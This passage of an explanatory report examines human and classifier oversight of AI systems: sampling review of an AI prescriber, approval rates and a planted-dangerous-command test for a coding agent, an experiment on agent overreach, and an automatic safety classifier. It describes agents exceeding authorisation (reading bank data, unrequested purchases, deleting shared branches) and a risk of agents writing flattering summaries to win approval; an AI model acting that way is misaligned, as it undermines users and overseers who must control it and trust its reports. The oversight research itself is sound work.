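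| Prescriptions reviewed | Reviewer catches every error | Reviewer catches 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| **50 (one weekly sample)** | 60% | 86% |
| **100 (first stage)** | 37% | 74% |
| **500 (first two stages)** | 0.7% | 22% |

An AI with a 1% error rate has better than a one in three chance of passing the first stage without an error, even if the reviewer would catch every one. The second stage makes the scheme much more informative. If a perfect reviewer finds no errors in 500 prescriptions, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.6%. But if the reviewer catches only 30% of errors, the same record is compatible with an error rate of up to 2%. The results of staged oversight are therefore hard to use without an estimate of the detection rate, which could be obtained by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer catches.

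The first 500 patients are too few to reveal rare errors reliably. If one prescription in 10,000 does serious harm, there is a 95% chance that the first 500 patients include no such case. That may be acceptable for acne creams, where the short list of treatments rules out most serious harm, but it is more worrying for renewals of diabetes or depression drugs.

Once the pilot reaches the sampling stage, the physician also has to notice if the AI gets worse, perhaps after a software update. Vara updated the AI models in PRAIM three times during the study, and a good record with one version doesn't automatically carry over to the next. Suppose the physician raises the alarm whenever a weekly sample of 50 contains three or more errors, and catches every error in the sample:

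| Actual error rate | Chance of an alarm in a given week |
|---|---|
| **1%** | 1% |
| **2%** | 8% |
| **5%** | 46% |
| **10%** | 89% |

A weekly sample of 50 prescriptions would quickly reveal a collapse in the AI's accuracy, but a doubling of the error rate could go unnoticed for months. Pooling results over several weeks helps. At a 1% error rate, six weekly samples have a 95% chance of including at least one error. But the AI keeps prescribing in the meantime, and if it writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, about 60 wrong ones will have gone out by then.

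Sampling also corrects very little harm directly. Reviewing 50 prescriptions out of 1,000 can catch at most about 5% of the errors, so d in the earlier formula can't exceed 0.05. An organisation can use the sample to decide whether to bring back full review, but the sample protects patients only if somebody acts on the result.

The Swedish trial suggests a way to find more errors with the same amount of reviewing. If a risk score sorted prescriptions as well as Transpara sorted mammograms, putting 85% of the errors in the top 7% of prescriptions, the error rate in that top tier would be about 12 times the average. At an overall error rate of 1%, a random sample of 50 prescriptions from the top tier would contain no errors only about 0.2% of the time, compared with 60% for a sample from all prescriptions. It is unknown whether software can predict an AI's prescribing errors anywhere near that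 well. The physician would still need to review some randomly chosen prescriptions, since that is the only way to find errors in prescriptions the score rates as safe.

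## Records and tests of people approving AI agents' actions

Coding agents are AI systems that edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked its user for approval by default before changing a file or running a command. This is human-in-the-loop oversight that happens dozens or hundreds of times a day. Unlike with drug alerts, a person is checking a machine's work.

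### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Anthropic takes the second figure to suggest that many users approve by reflex. But careful users would also approve 97% of requests if they had reason to object to only 3%, just as a careful doctor overrides most drug alerts when most are false alarms.

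Suppose that in every 1,000 requests, one is dangerous and users reject 30 others because they would rather the agent did something else. Users who catch every dangerous request would reject 3.1% of requests, and users who miss every one would reject 3.0%. The rejection rate, which Singapore's framework for agents suggests tracking, would therefore hardly change if reviewers stopped noticing danger.

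The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because users may have become less careful or the agent may have become better at proposing what they want. The approval rate also excludes actions that users have chosen not to be asked about. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. Someone who switches prompts off may still be supervising the agent, but isn't approving each action.

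### A dangerous command among ordinary requests

In a test that Anthropic reported in August, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the request. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

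Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, a language model that decides whether each action may go ahead:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| **Total** | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the difference, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when that command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. They had also just seen 50 harmless requests in a row, so they may have blocked less because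 they trusted the agent, not because they were tired.

The early figure matters more for tiering, because even if tiering had kept every tester as fresh as they were at the start, they would still have missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Even the exhausted reviewer in Turan's simulation does better, catching 20%.

The testers may have been unusually careless, because they weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless requests the testers or the classifier blocked in this test, which matters because a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%.

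The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding their judgement to the classifier's would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It published them in the announcement that made the classifier the default, where it also reported that business customers who use the classifier produce about 25% more code changes. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be due to chance, but an outside group should repeat the test with programmers working on their own projects.

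### Fewer requests, but no better detection

One independent experiment compared people who got many approval requests with people who got fewer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass nobody had asked for.

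People in the first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a language model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to people, including all seven cases of overreach. People in the third group set their own tiers before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and accessing private information.

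| | Asked about everything | Model screened first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| **Average number of requests** | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| **Overreach blocked** | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The second group is a good small test of tiering. The model sent every case of overreach to a person, while cutting the number of requests by 44% and raising the share that were overreach from 39% to 70%. The fatigue and rarity accounts both predict that people will detect more overreach under these conditions, but people in this group blocked slightly less, a difference small enough to be chance. The experiment took only about 11 minutes, though, so even people who had to answer all 18 requests probably didn't get very tired.

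The third group did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions to runtime, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 actions outright. Yan can't say why this group approved so much more at runtime. Some of its members also joined after the random assignment had ended, so this comparison is less reliable than the other one.

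People in the first group blocked more than four times the share of bad actions that Anthropic's testers did. They read plain descriptions of what the agent would do, including any recipient or amount of money, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Some of the actions they let through were harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of them approved.

### Whether risky requests get more attention

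Programmers say they adjust their checking to the risk. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. But only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

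If nearly half of Anthropic's testers had read every request carefully, they should have caught far more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. The survey covered different people, which may explain part of the gap, but its answers probably also describe what programmers intend to do better than what they do after dozens of requests.

A more basic problem is that users have to read a request to find out whether it is risky, whereas the Philadelphia nurses could hear that an alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm before deciding whether to go. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format it examined. A short command can start a long script, so even someone who reads every word may not learn what the command will do.

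*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't tell them enough to make an informed decision (some reports involved both). Because the reports cover only problems, they can't show how often approval works. They suggest that closer attention from users would not have prevented all of the damage.

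### Approving a plan instead of each step

Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole task and wait for approval before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single requests. Anthropic cites this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more.

The two percentages don't prove that users review plans more carefully than commands, though they may well do so. A plan combines many steps, and a user can reject it because of any one of them. If a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each step, they will object to at least one step in 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97^16) without being any more careful. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for changes, whereas rejecting a command interrupts work already under way.

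A better reason to think that plans suit human reviewers is that users most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*. Users also made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, in about 400,000 sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). A user who chose the goal can tell whether a plan serves it, but may have no opinion about a particular shell command.

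Plan approval fails when an agent does harm in a step that was not in the plan. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. A sensible plan to tidy up would not have revealed the deletions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do. Nobody appears to have planted errors in plans and counted how many users catch, so the detection rate is unknown.

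### From approving to interrupting

As people use Claude Code more, they approve fewer individual actions. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one instruction and everything the agent does in response.

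In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic sees this as a change in the kind of oversight. It says experienced users are more likely to step in when the agent goes off track than to check each step. On this reading, their move from human-in-the-loop to human-over-the-loop is sensible, because they know what the agent does well and their time is better spent watching for trouble than confirming hundreds of routine commands.

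Complacency is also consistent with these numbers. These users have had hundreds of mostly successful sessions, and Parasuraman's experiments suggest that this is when people stop looking. The extra interruptions don't rule out complacency, because users who have switched off approval requests can no longer correct the agent by refusing one, so some of the interruptions may just replace refusals. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase as small, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

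Interruptions per action may not have risen. In the study of 400,000 sessions, an instruction from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to about 12. If those figures apply here, new users interrupt about once per 100 actions and experienced users about 0.75 times per 100. This is only a rough check, because "expert" in that study referred to knowledge of the task, not experience with Claude Code.

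Some of the shift may have causes other than trust or attention. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, and Anthropic notes that some users may have taken a while to set it up as they preferred. People who disliked the agent's work probably also stopped using it before their 750th session. Choosing between the two readings would require knowing how many of the agent's mistakes each group caught, but the study counts only interruptions.

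The agent seems to respond to difficulty more than its users do. On complex tasks, it stops to ask questions roughly twice as often as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. These questions help only with problems the agent recognises, so it won't ask about an instruction it has confidently misread.

### Proposals to support the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to redesign the reviewer's job. Their position paper collects remedies from other fields and doesn't test them on agents. Some are familiar from medicine, aviation and baggage screening, such as breaks, practice without automation, planted errors, and recording one's own view before seeing the recommendation. Two others deal with how approvals are organised:

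- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together, so that the reviewer can judge related actions as a whole.
- The person who approves an action is not the one who benefits from it.

Requiring approval from someone who doesn't benefit from the agent's work would change current practice the most. A programmer who uses a coding agent also oversees it, and every refusal delays their own work. Some hospitals separated these roles by making doctors ask a pharmacist or specialist for approval, but a second person can't check hundreds of commands a day for every programmer.

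Reviewing finished work in batches is more practical if someone can still undo the work. It suits edits to files under version control, which keeps earlier versions, but not payments or database deletions.

Mitchell's group also proposes tracking acceptance over time to detect fatigue, and cites the study of primary care alerts by Ancker and colleagues as a model. Acceptance of drug alerts in that study was already so low that a fall would have been hard to detect, and a rise from an approval rate of 97% would be similarly hard to detect. Mitchell's group acknowledges that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that fast approvals look bad can wait ten seconds before clicking.

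Mitchell's group also worries that training could make future reviewers' jobs even harder. If developers treat approval as a sign of success and train agents on it, tired reviewers will reward whatever is easiest to approve, such as confident summaries that leave out awkward details. The group presents this as a risk, not a measured effect.

### Replacing the reviewer with a classifier

Anthropic has mostly gone the other way, and lets software do the approving. Its "auto mode", the default for new sessions on several plans since 14 August 2026, is itself a tiering scheme. In the version Anthropic described in March, each action falls into one of three tiers:

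| Action | Review before it happens |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files, and anything a user's narrower rules allow | None |
| Editing files inside the project | None, because version control makes the edits easy to review later |
| Everything else, including shell commands and outside services | The classifier decides |

The first two tiers are based on low severity and reversibility, as in Singapore's framework. In the third, the classifier assesses how dangerous an action is and whether the user authorised it. If it blocks the action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. There is also a category much like a hospital's hard stop, covering actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending private code outside the organisation.

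Like drug alert software, the classifier trades false alarms against misses. Its quick first stage blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one blocked. This cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, a trade-off Anthropic accepted. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about one in 90 of the first stage's blocks would be correct, compared with one in six after both stages.

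The 17% miss rate comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they can't include harmful actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Users have an advantage here because they know what they meant. The test with 1,053 testers could not show this advantage, because the planted commands were dangerous whatever the user wanted and the testers had no project of their own. The test is good evidence that a classifier spots obvious danger better than an inattentive person does, but weak evidence about which of them better identifies what the user asked for.

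Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing than the test. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so if the systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have the higher rate of serious harm overall. Users also chose their own mode, and some harmful commands in manual sessions may have run under a user's standing rule, without the user being asked to approve them.

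A classifier does have one clear advantage for anyone applying the risk rule. Its developer can measure its detection rate on thousands of known cases, and in the August test that rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. As with planted errors, the measurement covers only dangers that someone thought to include. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer an AI reviewer as the only alternative to constant prompts and give users few ways to control it, though Anthropic does let users add their own rules.

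Claude Code still goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In March, it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully.

Users should now see fewer requests, and a larger share of those requests should be dangerous. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block. German radiologists accepted about half of the rare safety-net prompts they saw. Programmers might respond just as well to a rare request that a classifier has already marked as suspicious. But they may have been doing something else for an hour when the request arrives, and Anthropic hasn't reported how many dangerous actions they catch when asked.
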